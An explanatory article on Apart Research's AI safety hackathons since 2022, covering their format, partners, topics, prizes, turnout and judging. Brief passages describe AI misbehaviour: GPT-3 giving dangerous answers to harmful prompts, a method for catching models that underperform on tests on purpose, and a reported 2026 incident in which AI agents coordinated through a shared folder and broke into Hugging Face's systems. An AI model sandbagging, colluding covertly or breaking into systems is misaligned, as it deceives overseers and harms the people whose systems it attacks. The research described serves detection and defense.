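# From Alignment Jams to Apart Sprints: Apart Research's AI safety hackathons since 2024

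## What were the Alignment Jams, and when did they become Apart Sprints?

Apart Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2022 it has run weekend hackathons, open to anyone, in which small teams choose a question about AI safety, work on it and hand in a written report. Apart first called these hackathons Alignment Jams, after "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It has called them Apart Sprints since about 2024. In late 2025 Apart described the hackathons as its way to "filter for talent". People who do well can go on to its longer programs.

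In the software industry, a hackathon is a short contest in which programmers build a working prototype by a deadline. Apart kept the deadline, the teams and the prizes, but asked for research instead. Each entry is a short paper, which might report an experiment on a language model or propose a policy.

Esben Kran founded Apart in 2022. According to his short autobiographical page, *Esben Kran*, he had co-founded a video game studio, studied cognitive science and set up a brain-imaging lab at Aarhus University before he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to look for work on brain-computer interfaces. He talked with AI safety researchers there, and he also noticed that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, was writing more than 15 percent of his code. He changed his mind about when general AI might arrive and started Apart instead.

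### The first weekend

Kran and Jonas Hallgren announced the first event in September 2022. In *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon* (2022), they invited people to study large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, roughly as a psychologist studies a person. Participants would ask the model questions and look for patterns in its answers, without examining its internals. Kran and Hallgren already called the weekend "this Alignment Jam", and they treated it as a trial to learn whether a hackathon could produce real research results, make participants more confident as researchers, and bring large numbers of people into the field.

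Judges were to score each project from one to ten on several qualities, including novelty, relevance to long-term alignment and how easily others could reproduce the work. The standard was fairly demanding for a weekend project. For example, a top score for generality might require a statistical test over more than 200 prompts.

Fifteen people took part and submitted seven projects after 44 hours, Kran reported in *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022). One team of four wrote 123 prompts asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, for help with harmful acts. The team rated 115 of the responses dangerous, while OpenAI's own warning system flagged only 22. The team did not generate the prompts systematically, so its numbers describe those 123 prompts and not the model in general. Another team tested whether the model could calculate expected risk, and raised its accuracy from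 35 to 81 percent by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, a trick that other researchers had introduced. A commenter called the result cool but asked for more controls, such as a random string of text in place of the added sentence. Weekend projects like these typically produce quick findings that still need checking.

### How a jam ran

The next two events followed in November and December 2022, and by spring 2023 the weekends had a settled format. Apart described it most fully in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* (2023), its announcement of two events that spring.

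A jam opened on Friday at 6 p.m. Central European Time with an introduction and a talk by a specialist. In March 2023 the speaker was Michael Aird, who led AI governance research at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In April it was Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. People who had come alone then looked for teammates, and work began at 7:30. Teams could have one to five members, down from a maximum of six in 2022. They had to submit a PDF report by 4 a.m. on Monday, which was still Sunday evening in California. Judges and other participants then read the reports, and on Wednesday the winning teams presented their work at an online ceremony.

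Apart tried more than one way of judging projects. Kran explained in *Join the AI testing hackathon* (2022) that everyone who had submitted a project to the December 2022 event could vote on the others for three days, after which the judges met to pick the top four. The November event ran on itch.io, a website for independent video games that also hosts "game jams", contests to make a game in a few days. Its page, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, shows 25 entries and 217 ratings.

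Apart made its events easy to join. It supplied starter code and lists of ideas, welcomed people who could not program, and recruited mentors to answer questions on Discord. Participants did not have to stay for the whole weekend. At the earlier events they had worked 16 hours on average, according to Kran, and one participant won a prize while also attending a retreat. The March 2023 event, which Apart called an "ideathon", required no technical work. Teams wrote proposals on AI governance cases that Apart had prepared with outside experts.

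People could take part online or at a local site, usually set up by a university group or an AI safety group. The sites in spring 2023 included Ho Chi Minh City, Copenhagen, São Paulo and Stanford. People at a local site might do little more than watch the opening together. In August 2023, for example, people were invited on Meetup, an events website, to watch the keynote at a coworking space and find a team.

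Hosts liked that Apart had already done the intellectual preparation. Renan Araujo ran a site with about 30 participants for Condor Camp, a program for Brazilian university students. In a comment on one of Apart's funding proposals, he wrote that he was giving money to the project because finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work for his organization. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three of the hackathons in London, also valued how little effort the events took to guide and mentor. Araujo was less sure about the quality of the research, and he wondered whether Apart put too much weight on publishing it. Kran answered that the judges had generally been "pleasantly surprised" by the work, given the time available. The hosts' views come from people who chose to host or fund the jams, so they are better evidence of why the model spread than of how good the reports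 were.

### The count at the start of 2024

Most of the figures for this period come from two proposals that Apart Research posted on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly. In the earlier one, from 2023, Apart counted 13 hackathons since November 2022, with over 900 participants and 168 projects, at more than 30 locations. In the later one, Apart reported 19 sprints, 1,248 participants and 209 projects since November 2022. It reported 17 sprints, more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects for 2023 alone, and said the number of locations had passed 50.

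The later proposal is undated, but Apart Research most likely wrote it in the last weeks of 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. In it, Apart looked back on 2023 and set targets for the first half of 2024. Apart then linked to it in an application to ACX Grants, the grant program of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* lists the resulting $59,000 award under 9 February 2024, although an automated check on the same page could not confirm the day.

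| Period | Events | Participants | Projects | Participants per event | Projects per event | Participants per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event, autumn 2022 | 1 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| November 2022 to the 2023 proposal | 13 | over 900 | 168 | about 69 | 12.9 | about 5.4 |
| Calendar year 2023 | 17 | over 1,000 | over 170 | about 59 | about 10 | about 6 |
| November 2022 to about the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 65.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

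The sprints thus averaged about 66 participants and 11 projects each. Apart's count leaves out the first event, although Kran and Hallgren had called it an Alignment Jam. Without it, the two events in November and December 2022 and the 17 sprints of 2023 add up to Apart's total of 19.

The last column needs some care, because six participants per project is more than the usual team limit of five. Even if every team had been full, well over a hundred of the 1,248 participants would not have been on a team that submitted a report. Many teams were smaller, so the real number was probably much higher. Apart did not define "participant" in the proposal, and the figure may be close to the number of people who registered. For one sprint, on the risks of many AI systems interacting, Apart reported over 150 sign-ups and 21 projects.

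Comparing the two proposals also suggests that the growth in 2023 came from holding more sprints. Between the first proposal and the second, Apart added six sprints, 41 projects and at most about 350 participants. The added sprints averaged about seven projects and no more than 58 participants each, compared with almost 13 projects and at least 69 participants before. This comparison holds only if Apart counted in the same way both times.

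All of these numbers come from Apart, which published them while asking for money. One reviewer on Manifund suggested they might be exaggerated. Apart replied that "all numbers presented are correct" and offered to supply evidence. It also described itself as a very small organization, with the equivalent of two full-time staff for much of 2023 and four by the time of the reply.

Apart's survey results are weaker evidence than its counts, because what people say they intend to do at the end of an enjoyable weekend is a poor guide to what they do a year later. After the first event, Kran reported an average rise of 12.5 percent in participants' probability of working in alignment. In both Manifund proposals, Apart gave the same self-reported rise of 9.15 percentage points in a similar measure, which suggests that it had not updated the figure with answers from the later sprints.

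Apart aimed to add 1,000 participants in the first half of 2024, which would have doubled the total in half the time it took to reach the first 1,000.

### From jam to sprint

No announcement of the new name has surfaced, and Apart does not seem to have given a reason for it. The change has to be dated from the names in Apart's ordinary documents, where the old one gradually disappears over some months.

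In its 2023 proposal, Apart wrote of "our Alignment Jam hackathons". In its proposal from around the start of 2024, it used the label "Research Sprints (Alignment Jams)" and later referred to "the Apart sprints", with a lowercase s. In its ACX Grants application, it wrote only of research sprints. On 19 April 2024, Kran announced a weekend on AI and democracy in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* (2024) and called it only a research hackathon.

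The format stayed almost the same while the name was changing. Like a jam a year earlier, that weekend began with a talk on Friday evening, though an hour later. Teams of one to five still had until 4 a.m. on Monday to submit a PDF, and the award ceremony was still on Wednesday.

A copy of Apart Research's profile page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stored on 8 May 2024 lists "Apart Sprints" next to the fellowship as one of the organization's programs and omits the old name. So Apart had adopted the new title by early May 2024, and probably not long before. On 18 July, Kran added a sentence on the Apart Sprints to *Apart Research*, a topic page on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. It called them "large-scale international events for research experimentation". The edit history on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site, shows that the earlier description had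 not mentioned the events.

The closest thing to a public notice of the name change is a comment on LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* topic page. The commenter proposed merging that page into the one on Apart Research "to accommodate the updated name", and complained that people were filing posts under the wrong heading.

Apart's leaders were among those who kept using the old heading. Kran had created it in May 2023, according to the record for *Alignment Jam* (Kran, 2023). Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Apart's co-director, filed the April 2024 announcement under it, and Kran did the same with a post in August 2024, a month after adding the new name to the other page. A February 2026 copy of LessWrong's topic page shows that the merger had still not happened.

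A group on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as efficiently as possible, also kept the title EA Forum's *Alignment Jams*, though it described its events as "research sprints". Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, used neither name when it described two early grants, together worth $130,050, as support for four "hackathons". It used the same word for another grant in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. By 2026 the old Alignment Jams web address opened a page with a new heading, Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, that invited visitors to "join our monthly hackathons".

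## Who chooses the topics and pays the prizes?

Since 2024 Apart has organized many of its sprints with an outside partner that wants a particular question studied. Apart told donors in November 2025 that partners can "commission" a hackathon on a topic they care about, find out which ideas and people turn up, and get to know promising participants by mentoring them. Apart recruits the participants, runs the weekend and collects the entries. The partner helps set the question and often supplies speakers, mentors or judges. The prize money may come from the partner, separate sponsors or a grant to Apart.

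### Commissions before and after the new name

Apart already worked this way when it called the events Alignment Jams. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation and AI, partnered with Apart to collect ideas for a report on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. This was the sprint mentioned earlier that drew more than 150 sign-ups and 21 entries. Apart said the weekend led to two contributions to the report and two papers at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

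Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, wrote that the deadlines had been tight but the process smooth, with "many more participants than I was expecting". Apart chose this praise for a funding proposal, but the foundation did organize another hackathon with Apart in 2024. Some teams that met there later entered the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2024), a competition to design AI agents that cooperate. The report itself came out in 2025 as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The funder Schmidt Sciences has since cited it in a call for research proposals, though the hackathon presumably deserves only a small part of the credit for that.

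Some partners paid Apart for such work. Around the start of 2024, Apart Research reported sponsorships and contracts worth between $1,000 and $20,000 each. It named three earlier sponsors: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI systems) and Entrepreneur First (which helps people found startups). It planned to bring in more partners.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, went furthest in using a sprint to get work done. It needed tasks for testing whether an AI could copy itself or carry out research and development without human help. One such task was to set up a program that watches a chip seller's website and sends an alert when the chips are in stock. At the Code Red Hackathon, on 22–24 March 2024, participants wrote these tasks for money. Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* lists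 rewards of $20 for a good idea and $200 for a good specification. To earn the reward for a finished task, a participant had to write it in METR's standard format, try it on a simple AI agent and have a person complete it. That reward was three times a professional's pay for doing the task, plus a bonus, so a task that took a software engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500.

METR also had to keep the tasks out of AI training data, because a model that has seen a test may pass it from memory. The local group Safe AI Lausanne therefore told participants to sign an agreement on data security and intellectual property. Apart wrote in 2025 that METR had obtained "hundreds" of tasks through the partnership while looking for people to hire.

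Other partners wanted something less specific. Apollo Research supplied the keynote speaker and one other speaker for the Deception Detection Hackathon in June 2024 (Apart Research, *Finding Deception in Language Models*). One team added increasing amounts of random noise to models' parameters to detect whether they were doing badly on a test on purpose. Noise normally makes a model worse, but the models that were hiding an ability got better at first. Although the team showed this in only two models, the idea was new and addressed exactly the subject that Apollo studies.

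CivAI, a nonprofit that shows policymakers what AI can do, used its weekend to gather more interactive demonstrations of the kind it uses, according to CivAI's *Hackathon* (2024). Participants also tried the company Goodfire's interpretability tools, most likely at the event that AISIG's *Hackathon* lists as "Reprogramming AI Models". At a July weekend on software to speed up alignment research, organizations in the field supplied the problems, according to EA Tech London and Safe AI London's *Supercharging Alignment Hackathon*.

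### Seventeen sprints

These are 17 of the sprints that Apart held or announced between March 2024 and December 2026.

| Date | Sprint | Theme | Partner | Cash prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 March 2024 | Code Red | Tasks for testing autonomous AI | METR | $20 to about $4,500 per contribution, no fixed pool |
| May 2024 | AI and democracy | Demonstrations of risks to society | | $2,000 |
| 28 June–1 July 2024 | Deception Detection | Detecting deception by AI | Apollo Research | |
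| 23–25 August 2024 | AI Capability and Risk Demos | Interactive demonstrations | CivAI | $1,000 |
| 2024 | Hackathon before the Concordia Contest | Cooperation among language models | Cooperative AI Foundation | |
| Before November 2025 | Reprogramming AI Models | Interpretability tools | Goodfire (probably) | up to $2,000 |
| 31 October–2 November 2025 | AI Forecasting | Forecasting AI | | |
| 21–23 November 2025 | Defensive Acceleration | Technology for defense against AI-enabled threats | BlueDot Impact | $10,000 or over $20,000 (accounts differ) |
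| 9–11 January 2026 | AI Manipulation | Measuring and preventing manipulation | Organizers of a workshop on AI manipulation | $2,000 |
| 30 January–1 February 2026 | Technical AI Governance | Tools for enforcing AI rules, five tracks | MIRI Technical Governance Team, Lucid Computing | $2,000 |
| 20–22 March 2026 | AI Control Hackathon 2026 | | Redwood Research | |
| 24–26 April 2026 | AI × Biosecurity | Defenses against biological threats, four tracks | BlueDot Impact, Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | $6,000 |
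| 24–26 July 2026 | Secret Loyalties | AI that secretly serves someone's interests | Formation Research | |
| 11–13 September 2026 | AI Incident Response | Responding to AI break-ins | CeSIA | |
| 23–25 October 2026 | AI Collusion | Secret coordination between agents, three tracks | Poseidon Research, AE Studio | |
| 6–8 November 2026 | Swarm Alignment | Failures in groups of agents, four tracks | AI Alignment Foundation, AE Studio | $4,000, plus $4,000 in Los Angeles |
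| 11–13 December 2026 | Agent Attribution | Who, if anyone, is steering an agent, three tracks | Abarian | $8,000 |

The partners are research nonprofits, startups and course providers. Redwood Research, for instance, was the partner for Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon 2026* (2026). But being named as a partner does not prove that an organization chose the topic alone. By October 2026, Apart's own research focused on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, according to Apart Research's *About*. The January 2026 sprint on manipulation was therefore close to Apart's interests, even though Apart coordinated it with the organizers of an outside workshop.

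### Have the topics become narrower?

The first jams had very broad themes, and teams had to find their own research questions within them. *Join the interpretability research hackathon* invited teams to create "interesting and fun research" on interpretability at the November 2022 event. A month later the theme was AI testing. Apart Research reported that the winning projects included work on how models represent ethical questions and on whether larger models become worse at counting letters.

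Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December, is about how to tell whether a human is closely directing an AI agent in a security incident, loosely supervising it or not involved at all. Responders need to know because they can contact or prosecute a human operator, but an agent acting alone requires a different response. Software that detects AI-written text can't distinguish these cases, since the AI wrote the text in all three.

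Apart divided this problem into tracks for collecting real examples of agent activity, simulating agents whose operators are known, and telling the cases apart. It also suggested clues, such as timing. An agent working alone may act on a regular schedule, while one under human direction acts after a message has come in and the person has had time to respond. Teams can combine tracks and choose their own methods.

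The October 2026 sprint on collusion came with even more preparation. According to Apart Research's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026), each question had links to earlier papers and code, a suggested project small enough for a weekend, and a rough estimate of the cost. A team could do the work on an ordinary laptop. This helps newcomers, who might otherwise spend much of the weekend looking for a question. It also means Apart and its partners have done more of the thinking in advance.

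The topics have generally become narrower, but unevenly. METR's request in March 2024 was at least as specific as anything in 2026, because it set even the format of the answer. The Defensive Acceleration Hackathon of November 2025 was open to almost any defensive technology, from testing wastewater for new diseases to rewriting old software in a safer programming language. The six sprints that Apart Research listed for October 2025 to April 2026 included one on forecasting and another on biosecurity.

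Tracks can also make a wide theme manageable without narrowing it much. According to Apart Research, the five tracks on technical AI governance in January 2026 ranged from computer hardware to international coordination. The tracks listed for the Montreal site of the Secret Loyalties sprint (Apart Research, 2026) had a much narrower theme: AI that someone has deliberately built to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without telling its users.

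News has recently influenced the topics as much as the partners have. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a shared folder and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apart had taken up the subject by September, when it asked participants in its *AI Incident Response Sprint* (allai.events, 2026) to turn the public evidence into methods that defenders and regulators could use. Its partner for the sprint was CeSIA, a French AI safety center. The sprint drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, according to *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026).

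Apart returned to the break-in for its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), this time to ask how groups of agents organize themselves and how people can oversee them. It also based part of its argument for holding the sprint on the 2025 report that its 2023 hackathon had contributed to.

### Have the prizes grown?

Cash prizes have gone up and down. Kran wrote in *Results from the language model hackathon* that the organizers gave out $2,000 at the first jam in 2022, half of it from Nonlinear, a group that supports AI safety projects. At the second, participants could win up to $1,000. The sprint on AI and democracy in May 2024 paid $2,000, with support from ACX, and CivAI's weekend that August offered $1,000. A hackathon on founding AI safety startups offered up to $1,000, according to Safe AI London's *Hackathon*, which gives no year.

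The November 2025 sprint with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offered at least five times the usual $2,000 in prizes. Apart reported over $20,000 from sponsors that included BlueDot and the funder Halcyon Futures, but Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, the listing for the Toronto site, gives a total of $10,000. Sponsors may have added money after Trajectory Labs wrote its listing, and Apart may have counted prizes other than cash, since the most promising teams could win a trip to London for a week at BlueDot's incubator.

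Two months later, the sprints on manipulation and technical governance each had a pool of $2,000 again. The pool then rose to $6,000 for the biosecurity sprint in April 2026. The Swarm Alignment sprint in November had $4,000 for the global contest, including $2,000 for the winning team, and another $4,000 for people who attended in person at AE Studio in Los Angeles. Those attending in person could win in both contests, while everyone else could compete for only half of the money. For Agent Attribution in December, Apart announced $8,000 in cash and said that more might follow.

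Sponsorship explains the differences between prize pools better than a steady rise does. The known pools grew during 2026, but the largest was in 2025, when BlueDot and Halcyon Futures contributed. The biosecurity sprint had a separate sponsor for each of its four tracks, and Agent Attribution also has four sponsors. Without such backing, Apart's standard prize pool seems to be roughly $2,000, the same in January 2026 as in 2022. The number of partners matters less, since the technical governance sprint had two and offered only $2,000.

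Computing credits complicate the comparison. Adaption, a company that sells a platform for training custom AI models, is giving every participant in Agent Attribution $500 in credits, and every member of a winning team $1,000. With 16 participants, the face value of the basic credits would equal the $8,000 in cash prizes. The credits probably cost Adaption much less than that, and they are useful only to people who want to use its platform. Apart has also promised anyone who refers a winner the same amount as the winner, so its total payout could be well above $8,000.

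Prizes are a fairly small part of what a sprint costs. In November 2025 Apart estimated that $12,500 would pay for a new hackathon for more than 300 people. The two early grants from Open Philanthropy came to about $32,500 for each of four hackathons. Someone who puts up a $2,000 prize pool therefore benefits from staff and a volunteer network that other donors have mostly paid for. Prizes are also small once a team splits them. Each member of a five-person team that won first place at Swarm Alignment would get $400 for a weekend's work.

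### The case for and against partners' topics

The main advantage of a partner is that it wants the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation had a report to write, and METR had models to test. For the manipulation sprint, the workshop's organizers invited the best teams to present posters in Paris. Partners also bring expertise that Apart's small staff may lack, which matters most in a specialized field such as biosecurity. They also put participants in touch with possible employers. The technical governance sprint offered its best participants quick access to interviews at Lucid Computing, and Abarian plans to talk to top teams about jobs or fellowships.

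In its proposal from around the start of 2024, Apart Research listed ways its work might fail. One was that a lack of "research taste" could lead it to run events on unimportant or even harmful topics. To prevent this, Apart promised to seek outside feedback on its choice of research, work with advisors from different backgrounds, and continue to submit results for peer review. The first two measures could stop a bad topic before an event, but peer review happens only afterward, and reviewers judge whether a paper is sound more than whether its question was the best use of several hundred people's time.

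Partners make this problem harder because organizations with money, staff and an urgent need are more likely to commission a sprint. An important question without such a backer may have to wait. All four sprints from September to December 2026 concern AI agents, and they share some of their backers. AE Studio was a partner in both October and November, and the AI Alignment Foundation was a partner in November and a sponsor in December. This concentration is easy to defend after the events of that summer, but it leaves less room for subjects that are out of the news.

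A partner's interests can also affect how judges score the work. Abarian builds systems that give early warning when AI escapes human control, and judges at Agent Attribution are supposed to favor projects that detect problems before they cause harm. That rule suits Abarian's business, though it is also sensible for a safety contest and there is no evidence that Abarian asked for it. Goodfire benefited from having people try its product, whether or not their projects improved AI safety. METR at least paid people directly for work it could use.

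Apart also warned in its proposal that its research or partnerships might unintentionally help organizations working to make AI more capable. It said that it discussed partnerships with external advisors, considered whether projects could advance AI capabilities, and followed a policy on what to publish. It did not name the advisors or explain what would make a partner unacceptable. Safety work is often hard to separate from capabilities work, because a better method for training or understanding a model can make it both safer and more useful. Adaption, for example, is a sponsor that sells model training to customers in general.

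Apart has been more specific about projects that could do direct harm. Before the May 2024 sprint, Kran acknowledged in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* that some demonstrations might be dangerous if people spread them irresponsibly. Two years later, the rules for biosecurity were stricter. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) described plans to review every entry for hazardous information before release and to withhold code or data that would make misuse easier. They also reported that the organizers had rejected some proposed tracks because participants would have directly tested the limits of biosafety measures.

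## How do the weekends run now, how often and at what size?

The weekend itself has changed less than the preparation for it. In October 2026 teams still had one to five members, according to Apart Research, and they still submit their reports as PDFs. They now have a little more time. For the Swarm Alignment sprint in November, Apart Research set the deadline at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", which is when Sunday ends in the world's last time zone. This is about nine hours later than the old deadline of 4 a.m. on Monday in Central Europe. Some talks now take place before the weekend. In January 2026 Apart Research scheduled two for the Wednesday and Thursday before the technical governance sprint.

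When people sign up, Apart asks how much experience they have in AI safety, from none to published work, and what they would like to work on. For the November sprint, they also had to give their LinkedIn and Google Scholar profiles or type "N/A". Apart made both optional for December, which may put off fewer newcomers who have no publications.

### From 153 sign-ups to 971

The AI x Democracy sprint, on 3–5 May 2024, was fairly typical of the early events under the new name. Alice Gatti of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, opened it with a talk about a test of whether models know things that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Simon Lermen, one of the judges, spoke on the second day about harmful AI agents. People took part online and at nine local sites in Europe, Vietnam and Africa. One of the four winning teams used AI to write fake public comments to US federal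 agencies and found that people asked to tell them from real ones were often unsure.

For a sprint in May 2024, Apart counted 153 sign-ups, about 60 people who submitted something and 23 entries. For the AI Incident Response Sprint in September 2026, Schipper gave totals of 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. That is more than six times as many sign-ups and ten times as many entries. The number of entries per 100 sign-ups rose from 15 to 24.

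Without team sizes for September 2026, it is unclear whether the higher ratio of entries to sign-ups means that people had become more likely to finish or that teams were smaller. In May 2024 an average entry had about 2.6 authors, so 39 percent of those who signed up submitted something. If teams were the same size in September 2026, the share rose to about 63 percent. If everyone worked alone, it fell to 24 percent. AI tools that can write code and draft text could have made it easier for one person to finish a report in a weekend.

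Two sprints are also too few to tell a trend from the appeal of a topic, and the September sprint was about a break-in that had been in the news that summer. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, a summary of Apart's sprint on founding safety companies, lists 101 sign-ups and 11 entries. That is 11 entries per 100 sign-ups, which shows how much the ratio varies.

Other counts do support the growth in size. In November 2025, Apart Research reported more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups at the Defensive Acceleration Hackathon, which was still under way. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that the manipulation sprint in January 2026 had over 500 participants from 26 countries and 70 projects. That was about half the November turnout, but several times the average of about 66 participants in the jam years.

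### Are the sprints monthly?

Apart Research advertises "monthly hackathons", and the known dates come close to that. Apart held or announced at least ten sprints for 2026. From the forecasting sprint of 31 October 2025 to the one planned for 11 December 2026, a new sprint began every 37 days on average. If any sprints in that period are missing from the list, the true average is shorter. The intervals were uneven: Swarm Alignment started two weeks after the October collusion sprint, while eight weeks passed between the April biosecurity sprint and the next known one in June.

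The Alignment Jams were more frequent. Apart counted 17 in 2023, or 1.4 a month, and seems to have kept this pace for some time under the new name. It held at least four sprints between 22 March and 1 July 2024. According to the log *Session 13* (2024), most members of an online alignment group that regularly took part did not expect to participate intensively in one of these sprints, because the previous "jam" had been about two weeks before.

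Apart's running totals give a longer view, though they don't fit together well.

| When | Events | Participants | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 |
| About May 2025 | 42 | over 3,500 | |
| November 2025 | 45 | over 5,000 | 485 |
| About January 2026 | 55 | over 6,000 | |
| April 2026 | over 55 | over 7,000 | |
| October 2026 | over 50 | over 8,700 | over 1,700 |

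The figure of 42 comes from a funding appeal that Apart Research posted shortly before its money was due to run out in June 2025. Apart had run 19 events by the start of 2024, so it held 23 more in about 17 months, again 1.4 a month. It added roughly 130 participants a month over the same period. At that rate, 1,000 new participants would have taken seven or eight months, so Apart probably missed its target of adding that many in the first half of 2024.

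In November 2025 Apart reported 45 hackathons in total and five since June, but adding five to the earlier total of 42 gives 47. Perhaps Apart counted two events differently in the two documents, or its spring total included two that hadn't happened yet. Depending on which number is right, Apart ran 0.5 to 0.8 sprints a month in the second half of 2025. A slower pace would make sense after the funding trouble, since Apart had warned donors that it might have to cut staff and programs.

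The total of 55 is almost certainly a broader count. It appears on Apart's Meetup page next to an invitation to the sprint of 30 January 2026, but only one sprint is known to have taken place between the November count and that date. The page also invites people to workshops and local meetups, so "events" may include some of those. Kamil Alaa, who runs Apart's operations, repeated the figure as "55+ events" in *AIxBio Hackathon* in April 2026.

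By October 2026 Apart Research was claiming "50+" sprints. This is compatible with the count of 55 but fits the lower count better. Adding the seven known sprints from January to September 2026 to the 45 held by November 2025 gives 52. If Apart had held 55 by January, it would have passed 60 by October and would presumably have said so.

Since 2024, Apart has moved toward fewer and larger sprints, whereas in 2023 it grew mainly by adding events. Between the start of 2024 and spring 2025, each sprint added an average of about 98 participants to the total. From November 2025 to October 2026, the average was roughly 500.

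The project totals are less reliable. An increase from 485 to 1,700 would mean more than 1,200 new projects in under a year. The sprints on manipulation and incident response and the Global South hackathon in June account for 520 of them. Another five sprints, including the Defensive Acceleration Hackathon if Apart had not yet counted its projects, would have to have produced about 140 each. That is possible, since Apart expected more than 100 teams at the biosecurity sprint. The figure of 485 may also have been out of date when Apart published it. Apart's count of locations probably was, because it gave "50+" in both early 2024 and mid-2025 and then "200+" in January 2026.

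### Who reads 234 reports?

Apart relies on outside judges to score the entries and write feedback. Schipper judged eight entries in September 2026. The email assigning them gave an estimate of 20 to 30 minutes each, including written feedback. At that rate, reviewing all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours, and Apart would need about 30 judges if each took eight.

Each judge gives a project three scores from one to five, one for its potential impact and originality, one for how soundly the team did the work, and one for how clearly the report presents it. In Apart's published rubric, a three means "solid hackathon work", roughly what a competent team could do in a weekend. Apart expects no more than about 5 to 10 percent of projects to earn a five on any one score. Judges also write a critique, which Apart passes on to the team without the judge's name. Apart says it aims to give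 every team feedback, but can't if the assigned judge doesn't send a review.

This is simpler than the scheme for the first jam in 2022, when judges scored several qualities out of ten. But the criteria still vary between sprints, so marks from different sprints can't be compared directly. For the biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned a panel of more than 40 judges who would score novelty, impact, rigor and clarity.

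Schipper worried about becoming more generous as the evening went on. Before opening the first report, Schipper copied out the rubric word for word and planned to ask the same questions of every report and justify each score in a sentence. Because the rubric requires a team to acknowledge its limitations to earn a three for execution, Schipper decided that a report that acknowledged none should normally get at most a two. A short script then compared the scores of the first four reports with those of the last four.

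All three averages had risen, execution by 0.25 points, impact by 0.5, and presentation by 0.75 (from 2.5 to 3.25). Schipper concluded that the standard for presentation had dropped by three quarters of a level.

The numbers alone are weak evidence for this. The later reports may have been better written, and with only four in each half, a few points make a large difference. There are 70 ways to divide Schipper's eight presentation scores into two groups of four, and in 36 of them the averages differ by at least 0.75. A gap that large would therefore appear about half the time even if the order of reading made no difference. Schipper also reread the four early reports and decided that two had been marked too harshly, which is better evidence. This judge's marking therefore probably drifted somewhat, but there is little evidence of how much or of whether other judges drifted too.

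Drift would matter most for close decisions, such as which project just misses a prize. Apart has corrected for a related problem at least once, at the sprint on startups, where it picked the winners with a linear mixed-effects model. This statistical method can estimate how harsh or lenient each judge is and adjust the scores. But if a judge is strict early in the evening and generous later, these differences can cancel out in that estimate, and the model may not correct for the change unless it also includes the order in which the judge read the reports.

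### The hubs

Apart now usually calls its local sites hubs, but the old name, "jam site", still appears occasionally. The Toronto listing on allai.events used it in September 2026 and showed five attendees. Other hubs do much more; the Los Angeles contest at the Swarm Alignment sprint, for example, was to end with short presentations and an audience vote.

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon, on 19–21 June 2026, depended on hubs more than most sprints did. Apart worked with local organizers in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region to build research communities outside the wealthy countries where most AI safety work takes place. Teams had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 entries.

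About 60 percent of the entries came from the hub cities, though some of those teams may have worked at home. New Delhi had the most, with 21, and Da Nang in Vietnam and Dodoma in Tanzania had one each. Apart provided the prizes, the central judging and the online platform. Local organizers found the venue and the participants, and some recruited their own speakers and judges. Santa Cruz, Bolivia, had a simpler plan, which was to stream Apart's talks and mentoring sessions while teams worked together, according to Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026).

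Hub organizers in Mexico and Colombia published detailed accounts. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* covers Mérida and Guadalajara, and Gelves (2026) describes the Colombian hub in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*.

| | Mérida and Guadalajara | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | three months | six weeks |
| Registered or applied | 106 | 179 |
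| Attended | 65, including 3 online | 33 on the first day |
| Entries | 19 | 11 |
| Cost | about $2,300 | about $3,430 |
| Cost per person attending | about $35 | about $104 |
| Entries in the top 20 percent worldwide | 1 | 6 |

The Mexican hubs were cheaper mainly because universities and a state innovation center lent them rooms for free, so most of the budget went to food and logistics. In Bogotá, Gelves rented a large house where people could work at night and some could sleep. Food took nearly half the money, and Apart paid about $3,030 of the total. Neither budget counts the time of the organizers, who were volunteers.

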